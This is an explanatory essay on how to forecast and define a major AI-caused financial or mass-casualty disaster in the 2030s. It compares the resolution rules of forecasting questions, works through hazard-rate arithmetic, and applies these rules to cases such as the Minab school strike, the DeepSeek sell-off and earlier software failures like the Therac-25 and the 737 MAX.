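# Will AI Cause a Major Financial or Mass-Casualty Disaster in the 2030s? The Forecasts and How to Judge Them

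## The question and the ideas needed to judge an answer

An AI-caused disaster is a single event that causes a large loss of life or money and would not have happened, or not on that scale, without something an artificial intelligence (AI) system did or produced. Examples would be a market crash set off by automated trading programs, or a midwinter power failure that killed dozens of people after a faulty AI control system shut down the grid. Government officials, heads of AI companies, panels of experts and websites that pool forecasts have all predicted events of this kind. The question is whether at least one will happen between January 2030 and December 2039, with losses of tens to thousands of lives or billions of dollars. Human extinction is a separate subject and is harder to forecast.

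Two of these predictions sound similar. In October 2023, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, said that a financial crisis triggered by AI within a decade was "nearly unavoidable" unless the government intervened (The Washington Times, 2023). In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and other forecasters, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

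Only the survey answer comes with a probability, a threshold and a date, so in January 2051 anyone will be able to check whether such an event took place and grade the experts. Gensler gave no probability and no minimum size for the crisis, and his dates were loose. Vice's *SEC Head Financial Crash Caused by AI Nearly Unavoidable* reports that he placed it as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s, and elsewhere he spoke of "the crisis of 2032 or 2028 or whatever". His condition also makes the forecast harder to grade, because if regulators act and no crisis comes, he can say that they prevented it. He did offer a partial test, which was that investigators would later trace the crisis to one model or one data supplier that many firms had relied on.

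The experts' forecast is more precise than Gensler's, but it could still turn out to be less accurate. The 62% probability by 2050 also covers the years before 2030 and the 2040s, so it doesn't give the probability for the 2030s alone.

### Three questions about one decade

Even with an agreed threshold, people who discuss the 2030s often run together three questions:

- **An event by 2040:** will at least one disaster happen between now and the end of 2039?
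- **The first event in the 2030s:** will the earliest disaster fall in that decade?
- **Any event in the 2030s:** will at least one disaster fall in that decade, whatever happened before it?

If a disaster happened in 2028, the answer to "Will there be a disaster by 2040?" would be yes, and the answer to "Will the first disaster happen in the 2030s?" would be no. The question "Will any disaster happen in the 2030s?" would still be open.

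The same beliefs can produce three different probabilities, any of which could be reported as "the chance of an AI disaster in the 2030s". Suppose the chance of at least one disaster is 30% before 2030 and 40% in the 2030s, and that neither period affects the other. The probability of any disaster in the 2030s is then 40%. The probability that the first disaster falls in the 2030s is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, because the years before 2030 must pass without one. The probability of at least one disaster by 2040 is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%, because only two disaster-free periods would prevent that outcome.

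The assumption that the periods do not affect each other is a simplification. A disaster in 2028 might lead to strict safety rules that lower the risk for the following decade. It might also show that AI systems were more dangerous than most people had thought, and a sensible forecaster would then raise their estimate of the risk.

### The basic terms

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Rain forecasts have good ones. According to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, a 40% chance of rain this afternoon means a 40% chance that at least one hundredth of an inch will fall at any given point in the forecast area between noon and 6 p.m. The rule fixes the amount, the place and the period, so it is clear that a few drops, rain after 6 p.m. or rain in the next county does not count.

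Forecasters can write rules for disasters in the same way. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether any G20 country would suffer, before 2025, a disaster to its infrastructure that cost more than $1 billion and was "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. The sum, countries and deadline are clear, but "widely attributed" requires some judgment. The 84 people who answered put the chance at about 1%, and the question resolved as No in January 2025. Small differences in the rules can reverse a result. As the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* explains, two Metaculus questions about AI disasters require a system to behave unexpectedly, which excludes an attack ordered by a person. A question on Manifold, where users trade on outcomes, includes deliberate misuse.

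Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. In NPR's *Confusion With a Chance of Clarity* (2014), the meteorologist Jason Samenow explained that a 20% chance of rain means measurable rain in two of every ten similar weather situations. A forecaster is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance, so rain on one of those days is no evidence of a mistake. By the same reasoning, the Metaculus result is little evidence of who was right, because a person who had given the cyberattack a 20% chance would also have expected a No. Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts. For a related reason, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini urges people to attach a confidence to refutable predictions about AI, so that those who turn out wrong can see whether they were confident or only guessing.

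A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per unit of use. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* put the number of fires in American residential buildings at 343,000 in 2024. The country had about 146.7 million housing units that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Inventory Estimate*. That is roughly one fire a year for every 430 homes, or 0.23%. A homeowner who knew nothing else could start from that figure when estimating their own risk.

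The reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. "All American homes" is one candidate, but most homeowners know something about their own house that suggests a narrower class. Cooking caused nearly half of the 2024 fires, so an empty house belongs in a safer class than one where people cook often. The right class also depends on which outcome matters. Portable heaters accounted for 3% of home heating fires between 2017 and 2019 but for 41% of the fatal ones, according to the U.S. Fire Administration. Someone who counted only how often heaters start fires would badly underestimate how many deadly fires they cause. Inferring the rate of deadly AI failures from a list of minor ones could lead to the same mistake.

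Exposure is how much people use a technology in places where its failure could do harm. In the fire example, exposure is the number of homes. Twice as many homes, each with the same risk, would mean about twice as many fires. American housing grows by around 1% a year, so changes in exposure barely affect a fire forecast from one year to the next. Exposure matters far more for a technology that hospitals, banks and power companies are still adopting, because the yearly number of accidents could rise even if each system became safer.

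The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a fire in a house with ageing wiring, it rises slowly each year. Outside conditions can also change it, as they do for river floods. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a "100-year flood" is one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, and that new buildings, dams and shifts in climate can alter which floods qualify. The name misleads people into thinking that such floods come at regular intervals. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" over 98 years ranged from 4 years to 28. A quiet period does not by itself make a flood or an AI disaster overdue.

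A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The research behind the term came from a U.S. government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which six teams assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists "the outside view", which means starting from a base rate, among the habits and traits associated with accuracy. The tournament's questions covered events months to a year away, so a good record on them is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting 2039.

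The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. These systems' records also cover short periods, since a system can enter the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts.

### The chance of at least one event

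If the hazard rate stays constant at *r* per year, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

**P = 1 − exp(−rT)**

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The formula comes from working out the chance that nothing happens. Cut the period into many short steps, each with a small chance of an event, and multiply together the chances of getting through every step safely. As the steps shrink, the product approaches exp(−*rT*). Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of one event or more.

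At 5% a year for ten years, *rT* is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, the chance of at least one event is about 39%. Adding up ten years at 5% gives 50%, which is the average number of events per decade. It is higher than the chance of at least one event because about 9% of such decades would contain two or more. USGS uses the same kind of calculation to tell homeowners that a house in a 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

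The formula also shows how much the answers to the three questions about the 2030s can differ. The table uses a constant rate from January 2027 onward.

| Yearly rate | An event by 2040 | First event in the 2030s | Any event in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 34% | 39% |
| 20% | 93% | 47% | 86% |
| 50% | over 99% | 22% | 99% |

As the rate rises from 20% to 50%, the chance that the *first* disaster happens in the 2030s falls by more than half, because the first one would probably happen before then. Someone who gives a low number on that question may therefore be very worried.

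The rate for AI is unlikely to stay constant. When it changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces *rT*. For example, if the rate is 1% in 2030 and 2031 and doubles every two years, it reaches 16% in 2038 and 2039. The yearly rates add up to 0.62, which gives a 46% chance of at least one disaster in the decade. A forecaster who measured 1% at the start and assumed it would stay constant would put the chance at a little under 10%.

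Uncertainty about the rate matters too. The National Weather Service notes that a forecaster can arrive at a 40% chance of rain by being 80% sure of showers over half the area, or 40% sure of rain over all of it. Forecasts of an AI disaster can also match for different reasons. Suppose Ana is certain the rate is 5% a year, which gives her 39% for the decade. Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is so dangerous that the rate is 50% a year, and a 60% chance that it poses no danger of this kind, which gives him almost 40%. If the years 2030 to 2034 pass without a disaster, Ana still gives the second half of the decade 22%. Ben should fall to about 5%, because five years without a disaster would be very surprising if his dangerous case were true. Since similar forecasts can rest on such different beliefs, it helps to ask forecasters how they got their answers.

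### Why a bounded disaster is easier to forecast than extinction

Forecasters of bounded disasters can count precedents, because software has failed, markets have crashed, and automated machines have killed people. Human extinction has no precedent, so Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, had to use other alleged threats to the species, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological warfare. The resulting estimates ranged from zero to 0.056%. Their arithmetic mean was about fifteen times their geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying values instead of adding them, so the answer depended heavily on the averaging method.

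People can also check the result. After a crash or a mass poisoning, investigators can establish the cause, and forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* points out that a trader who bets Yes on extinction can never collect, because if the bet is correct, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Traders therefore have a reason to bet No whatever they believe, which makes the market price a poor guide to their opinions.

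The forecast is still hard to make. Flood estimates draw on records from more than 7,500 river gauges, yet they can still be very uncertain. For the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS's 90% range runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet of water per second. Large disasters that investigators could attribute to AI are far rarer than floods, so adding or removing one or two can change the estimated rate several times over. AI also changes faster than river valleys do. Developers replace their models within months, and companies keep finding new uses for them. A failure rate from the systems of the 2020s may turn out much too high for those of 2035 if the newer ones are more reliable, or much too low if people have put them in charge of more.

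## What would count as a disaster caused by AI

On February 28, 2026, missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the first day of a war in which the U.S. military used AI-enabled software to help choose its targets. Whether the strike counts as a disaster caused by AI depends on the definition, and forecasters have written very different ones. Because so few large cases are on record, counting Minab or leaving it out can by itself change an estimate for the 2030s.

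### The main rules

The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The event also has to be "AI-driven". The Institute's summary of the results doesn't define that term, but respondents evidently thought it could cover misuse and war. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

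Metaculus has two questions about events "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and the other at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a single threshold of $1 billion and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet it, as would 60 deaths plus $400 million in damage. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copies a question from Nicholas Carlini's set and has no threshold. Traders instead estimate how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars in damage, an AI system will cause within three days.

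The highest threshold for deaths comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a project of MIT and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale of harm. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The top level, "catastrophic", means, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

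| Rule | Deaths | Money | Money per death | What AI must have done | Harm added up over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | Driven the event | One event |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | Malfunctioned | One event |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | Malfunctioned | One event |
| Manifold, $1 billion | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | Caused it directly; no AI, no event | One event |
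| Carlini's question | Counted in thousands | Counted in billions | $1 million | Been the primary cause | Three days |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | Varies with the kind of risk | Five years |

The fourth column divides each money threshold by the matching number of deaths. LEAP's ratio is 20,000 times the Delphi study's. Only the $1 billion Manifold question explicitly puts a price on a death. The other ratios are probably by-products of round numbers, but they still affect which kind of harm a forecast mostly covers. An event will most likely meet the LEAP rule through deaths, because accidents that kill 50 people are much more common than losses of $100 billion. In the Delphi study, an event can reach the top level more easily through financial losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easy to quantify,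 and that the examples given for each level may not be equally bad.

A risk could also reach the top level of the Delphi scale without killing anyone, for instance through "authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech, a research group that put the scale online, notes that experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A high rating in this study is therefore weak evidence that experts expect mass deaths. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion crash has no obvious place.

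### How much of the blame AI must carry

A but-for cause is one without which the event would not have happened. Most disasters have several. Suppose an AI system misreads a pressure gauge, a tired engineer ignores the alarm, and an explosion follows that would not have happened without both errors. A but-for rule counts that explosion as an AI disaster, even though it could equally be called a staffing disaster. The $1 billion Manifold question narrows the test by also requiring that the harm follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output.

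Under Carlini's rule, a disaster counts only if AI is the primary cause, a standard Carlini compares to legal or moral fault. If an AI system designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. If an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes reviews and signs the design, a collapse is the engineer's fault and doesn't count. A company that kept one person in the approval chain, with only seconds to check each decision, would therefore rarely produce a disaster that counts, however much of the work AI did.

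The rules also differ on deliberate harm, which the Metaculus questions exclude and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues includes. The study's categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could come from misuse, misaligned goals or accidents. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both.

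The $1 billion Manifold question covers only some misuse of AI. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI system to cause it and leaves the planning to the system, but not if the person does the planning and uses AI as a research assistant. As AI agents take on longer tasks, more attacks will probably qualify, so the forecast probability could rise even if the number of attackers doesn't.

The exclusion for negligence may be the hardest to apply. The Metaculus rules exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which concerns a million deaths, excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Investigators of industrial accidents nearly always find something that somebody should have checked, so a strict reader could disqualify almost any disaster. The exclusion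 may also rule out more disasters over time, because operators will have been warned about any type of failure that is already well known.

A definition of an AI disaster must also specify which systems count as AI. The $1 billion Manifold question requires a "sufficiently advanced" model and excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition. That would rule out the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The rule is harder to apply to products that combine a database, an image classifier and a large language model, because whether a disaster counts could depend on which component made the error.

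### One event or many small ones

Most of these rules concern a single event, which fits the ordinary meaning of "disaster". Carlini's three-day limit is less strict than it looks, because all deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault count towards the total. A worldwide fleet would have to cause about 120,000 deaths a year to reach a thousand in three days.

Another Manifold question, on whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths before 2036, has no such limit. Its creator has said that deaths from one fleet of self-driving cars would be added up over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The question could therefore resolve Yes because of a technology that saved lives overall.

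The creator of another Manifold question issued two clarifications on the same day in January 2026. In one, the creator said that processes that slowly accumulate casualties, such as health insurers using AI to deny care, would not count. In the other, the creator said that a discrete event is unnecessary and that academic studies linking AI use to a spike in suicides could be enough. Traders have to guess how quickly casualties must rise to count as a spike.

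### The school in Minab

Counts of the dead in Minab differ slightly. The town's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. All three figures are above 100 and far below 1,000, so the result under each rule is the same whichever count is used.

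In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The U.S. military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

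The software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and proposes targets. The most detailed account of its role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, did not assess the site. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

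According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, other press reports also blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former officials told him that the AI systems used in the war had largely performed as programmed.

The role of any particular AI model is unknown. Maven was running Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that the use did not break the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Published accounts do not establish whether Claude handled the school's record at all, or whether another part of Maven passed an old label directly to the list.

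The strike might have happened without AI, because human planners could have made the same mistake from the same record. American forces have killed more civilians than this in a single incident without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew.

The case for AI as a but-for cause rests on speed. Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A slower process might have left the school off that day's list, or given somebody time to notice the children. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said that many civilian deaths result from unchallenged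 false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

Based on the published evidence, the old record and the missing review seem more likely than AI to have been the main cause, with AI contributing. Evidence of how the site moved from the database to the approved list could change this.

The Minab strike killed three times as many people as the LEAP rule requires, so whether it counts depends on whether it was "AI-driven". The Metaculus question with the lower threshold would probably resolve No despite the toll, since nobody has shown a malfunction and the people involved appear to have been negligent. The Manifold rule values each death at $10 million, which puts the 156 deaths at $1.56 billion. Its examples include a strike by AI-led military hardware that the operators did not intend and would not have made manually. Minab fits this poorly, because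 people approved the target and aimed at the building they meant to hit, but believed it was something else. Carlini's rule would treat the deaths as a human fault because people approved the target, so it would attribute none of them to AI.

### A share sell-off and an attack on refrigerators

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI model that had apparently cost little to train. Investors sold shares in companies that depended on heavy AI spending, and the technology sector lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, ten times the dollar threshold in the LEAP question.

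Investors were reacting to news about a product, and no AI system had failed or attacked anyone. The fall in share prices also differed from the loss of a factory in a fire, because the companies still had their staff and equipment, and buyers got the shares more cheaply. If such falls counted as damage, ordinary market news about AI could repeatedly meet a $100 billion threshold, and forecasts on the question would tell readers little about how dangerous AI is.

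The $1 billion Manifold question generally excludes stock market swings. Its two examples are a company whose shares sink because of something its AI said and a temporary crash that soon recovers, like the flash crash of 2010. It is unclear whether a lasting crash set off by trading programs would count, though that is close to what Gary Gensler predicted. Bank failures and lost jobs would be real damage, but a trader would have to guess whether the question's creator saw them as a direct consequence of AI.

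The French case is difficult because nobody has identified the attackers or confirmed that they used AI. In October 2026, hackers broke into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French grocery stores and raised temperatures to as high as 122°F (50°C), which spoiled food and started some fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put the losses at "tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*). Landymore thinks the hackers probably used AI to some degree, because so many programmers do.

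That inference rests on how common AI is, so it would apply to almost any cyberattack in 2026. If writing some of the code with AI were enough, nearly every large attack of the 2030s would count as an AI disaster. The attack is also too small for every rule that sets a money threshold, since even a loss of €90 million would be about a tenth of the lowest one. A much larger version would still fail the Metaculus test because it was deliberate. Under the Manifold rule, investigators would have to find out who planned it, which is difficult when they don't know who the attackers are.

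The next table applies each rule to the three cases and ignores the deadlines.

| Rule | Minab strike | DeepSeek sell-off | French refrigerator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Arguable: was it "AI-driven"? | Only if lost share value is damage | No: too small |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | Probably not: no known malfunction | No: no malfunction | No: too small and deliberate |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | No: too few deaths | No: no malfunction | No: too small and deliberate |
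| Manifold, $1 billion | Probably not: people chose the target | No: market swing | No: too small |
| Carlini's question | Probably zero: people approved it | Probably zero: investors' choice | Probably zero: attackers at fault |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | No: "severe" at most | Only if lost share value is a loss | No: too small |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Two people with the same view of AI can give very different forecasts solely because they define an AI disaster differently. Someone who counts Minab believes one has already happened and should answer "Will there be one by 2040?" with nearly 100%, while someone who requires a malfunction might answer 20%.

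The LEAP results show how this can complicate a survey. The panel answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, at least eleven weeks after the Minab strike. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. That figure would probably have been higher if most respondents had thought the strike qualified, unless they assumed that only future events counted. They may also have known little at the time about the software's role.

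Forecasts also depend on the size of the threshold. On two questions about malfunctions before 2032, Metaculus users gave 80% for the one with the lower threshold and 40% for the one with the higher.

Forecasts differ even when people answer the same question. The public's median on the LEAP question was 35%, 27 points below the experts'. Different readings of "AI-driven" may explain part of that gap, but people probably also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between forecasts from different questions, but less of the gap between people who answered the same one. A survey could measure the effect of definitions directly by asking every respondent whether Minab counts.

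### Who would decide

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves. The creator of the $1 billion question has promised not to bet on it, which removes one conflict of interest. The question about AI being blamed for 1,000 deaths relies on official reports or major news coverage. In borderline cases, its creator or the site's moderators make a good-faith judgment on the balance of evidence.

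News coverage can be misleading about whether AI caused a disaster. IBTimes UK's headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reads like an official attribution of the Minab deaths to AI, but the article is about an unreleased review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed.

Official reports are more careful but can take a long time. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. The 1,000-death question resolves as No if nobody has documented a case by its deadline, even if a government has kept one secret. Questions about the 2030s need a resolution date well after December 2039, or an event in the decade's last months may go uncounted because its investigation is unfinished.

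Nobody will ever check the Delphi study's percentages against actual outcomes. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, and note that small changes to the examples on the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold they use for comparison.

### What incident reports miss

Laws in California and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain incidents, and those reports could eventually give forecasters better evidence than newspaper archives. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on these laws and on rules from other industries to set criteria for which incidents need an international response, then tests the criteria on ten cases. They worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's part was easy to identify. They immediately excluded a case of military AI targeting, because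 the criteria follow the exemptions in existing regulation. A list of incidents with the same exemption would omit Minab regardless of what the Pentagon concluded, so forecasters who relied on it would miss that case.

California's law SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It has no provision for adding incidents together. If the same fault in a medical AI system killed ten people in each of six hospitals, the deaths could count as six separate incidents, each below the threshold. European rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues included a similar step in their criteria.

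The but-for test does not work for some harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Nobody can establish from a single conversation whether a particular user would have come to harm without the chatbot. A change in the rate of such harm across the population would be easier to detect, and Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators monitor for such changes.

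Developers also may not see the harm. A company can see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Most reporting duties in the two laws begin only after harm has occurred, so the company may not have to report anything. Amodei's answer about Minab shows that a company can know about a disaster without knowing whether its model was involved.

Public databases collect a wider range of events, but sorting them is difficult. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that harmful incidents have surged as AI use has spread, and some databases now use AI to classify them. In June 2026, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covered a U.S. government restriction on exports of an Anthropic model. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*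 (2026) labels the restriction an "AI Hazard" because losing access to the model could plausibly cause harm. A forecaster who counted hazards as near-disasters would therefore include a government's attempt to limit access to AI.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that the language models used to classify incidents sometimes invent details and tend to give severity ratings within a narrow band of the scale. This clustering would make it harder to tell an incident that injured a few people from one that killed fifty.

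## Base rates from past failures of software and automated systems

Systems that learn from data have a short history with very few large disasters, so forecasters who want a base rate usually start with older software and automation. The table lists six well-known failures and one disputed recent case, the strike on the school in Minab.

| Date | What failed | Deaths or loss | Did the harm last? | Human share |
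|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 to January 1987 | Therac-25 radiation machines gave six massive overdoses | 3 deaths, plus serious injuries | Yes | Designers removed hardware safeguards; the maker dismissed reports |
| May 6, 2010 | A selling program set off the "flash crash" in U.S. shares | Dow Jones index 9.16% below its previous close | Mostly not: prices rebounded | A trader chose a program that ignored prices |
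| August 1, 2012 | Knight Capital's order system flooded the market | $460 million | Yes | A technician missed one server; nobody checked |
| October 2018 | Flight software forced down a Lion Air 737 MAX | 189 deaths | Yes | Boeing relied on one sensor and misjudged pilots |
| March 2019 | The same software forced down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX | 157 deaths | Yes | The same, and airlines were still flying the plane |
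| July 19, 2024 | A CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers | $5.4 billion for large U.S. companies alone | Yes | The company released a faulty update |
| February 28, 2026 (disputed) | AI-enabled software proposed a school in Minab as a target | 156 deaths or more | Yes | Staff kept an outdated record and approved the target |

None of the first six failures came from a system that had learned its behavior from data. They are still useful precedents because in each case people had given a computer a task where a mistake could do serious harm before anyone stepped in.

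### How people and software failed together

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses, with only eleven machines installed. Three patients died, according to a list of fatal software failures in the trade magazine eWeek. The Therac-20 had related software problems, but nobody noticed these until after the Therac-25 accidents because its interlocks had prevented injuries.

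AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. It also left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated one in Ontario seven months earlier.

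Programming mistakes played an unusually large part in these accidents. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, where the designers left something out or did not plan for certain conditions.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that more common pattern. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to counter the nose's tendency to pitch up. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both crashes, false data from a single sensor led MCAS to force the plane into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer pull out. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it act on one sensor and had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the 346 deaths on Boeing's engineers,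 a lack of openness among its managers and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Losses that lasted and prices that recovered

Financial failures are harder to compare, because a fall in prices can reverse. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, using a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. So as other traders sold more, the program sold faster. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy then withdrew. The Dow lost 573 points in five minutes, according to testimony by the SEC, the U.S. stock market regulator.

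Extracts from the official report in TraderPlanet describe more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their values moments before, some at a penny a share. Prices then returned to their earlier levels, and the exchanges canceled those extreme trades. A sale at 40% below the earlier price was not canceled, so the seller bore the loss, but the buyer made a matching gain. The lasting damage was therefore a small fraction of the fall in market value.

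The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician at Knight, a brokerage, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a trading function unused since 2003. When new orders activated the old function, the server kept sending trades without registering that it had already filled the orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight never recovered the money it lost, but some other traders got better prices because of the error, so the economy as a whole lost less than Knight did.

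The CrowdStrike outage did the most lasting financial damage of the three. The company's security software ran on computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and one faulty update crashed them around the world. The insurer Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the largest U.S. companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and it expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that. Neowin reported a worldwide estimate of about $15 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites estimates in the tens of billions for the United States alone. All of these figures are between $1 billion and $100 billion, so the disagreement would affect only a forecast with a threshold in that range.

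### What incident databases add

Public databases collect thousands of smaller failures that involve AI. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced archive, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Such archives show which kinds of failure have begun to appear and how they happened. They also give a lower bound on the true amount of harm.

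The yearly totals are harder to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up three quantities. In simplified form:

**recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported**

Suppose use doubles, harm per use falls by a third, and the share of harms that people report rises by half. The number of reported harms then doubles, because 2 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 2, even though each use has become safer.

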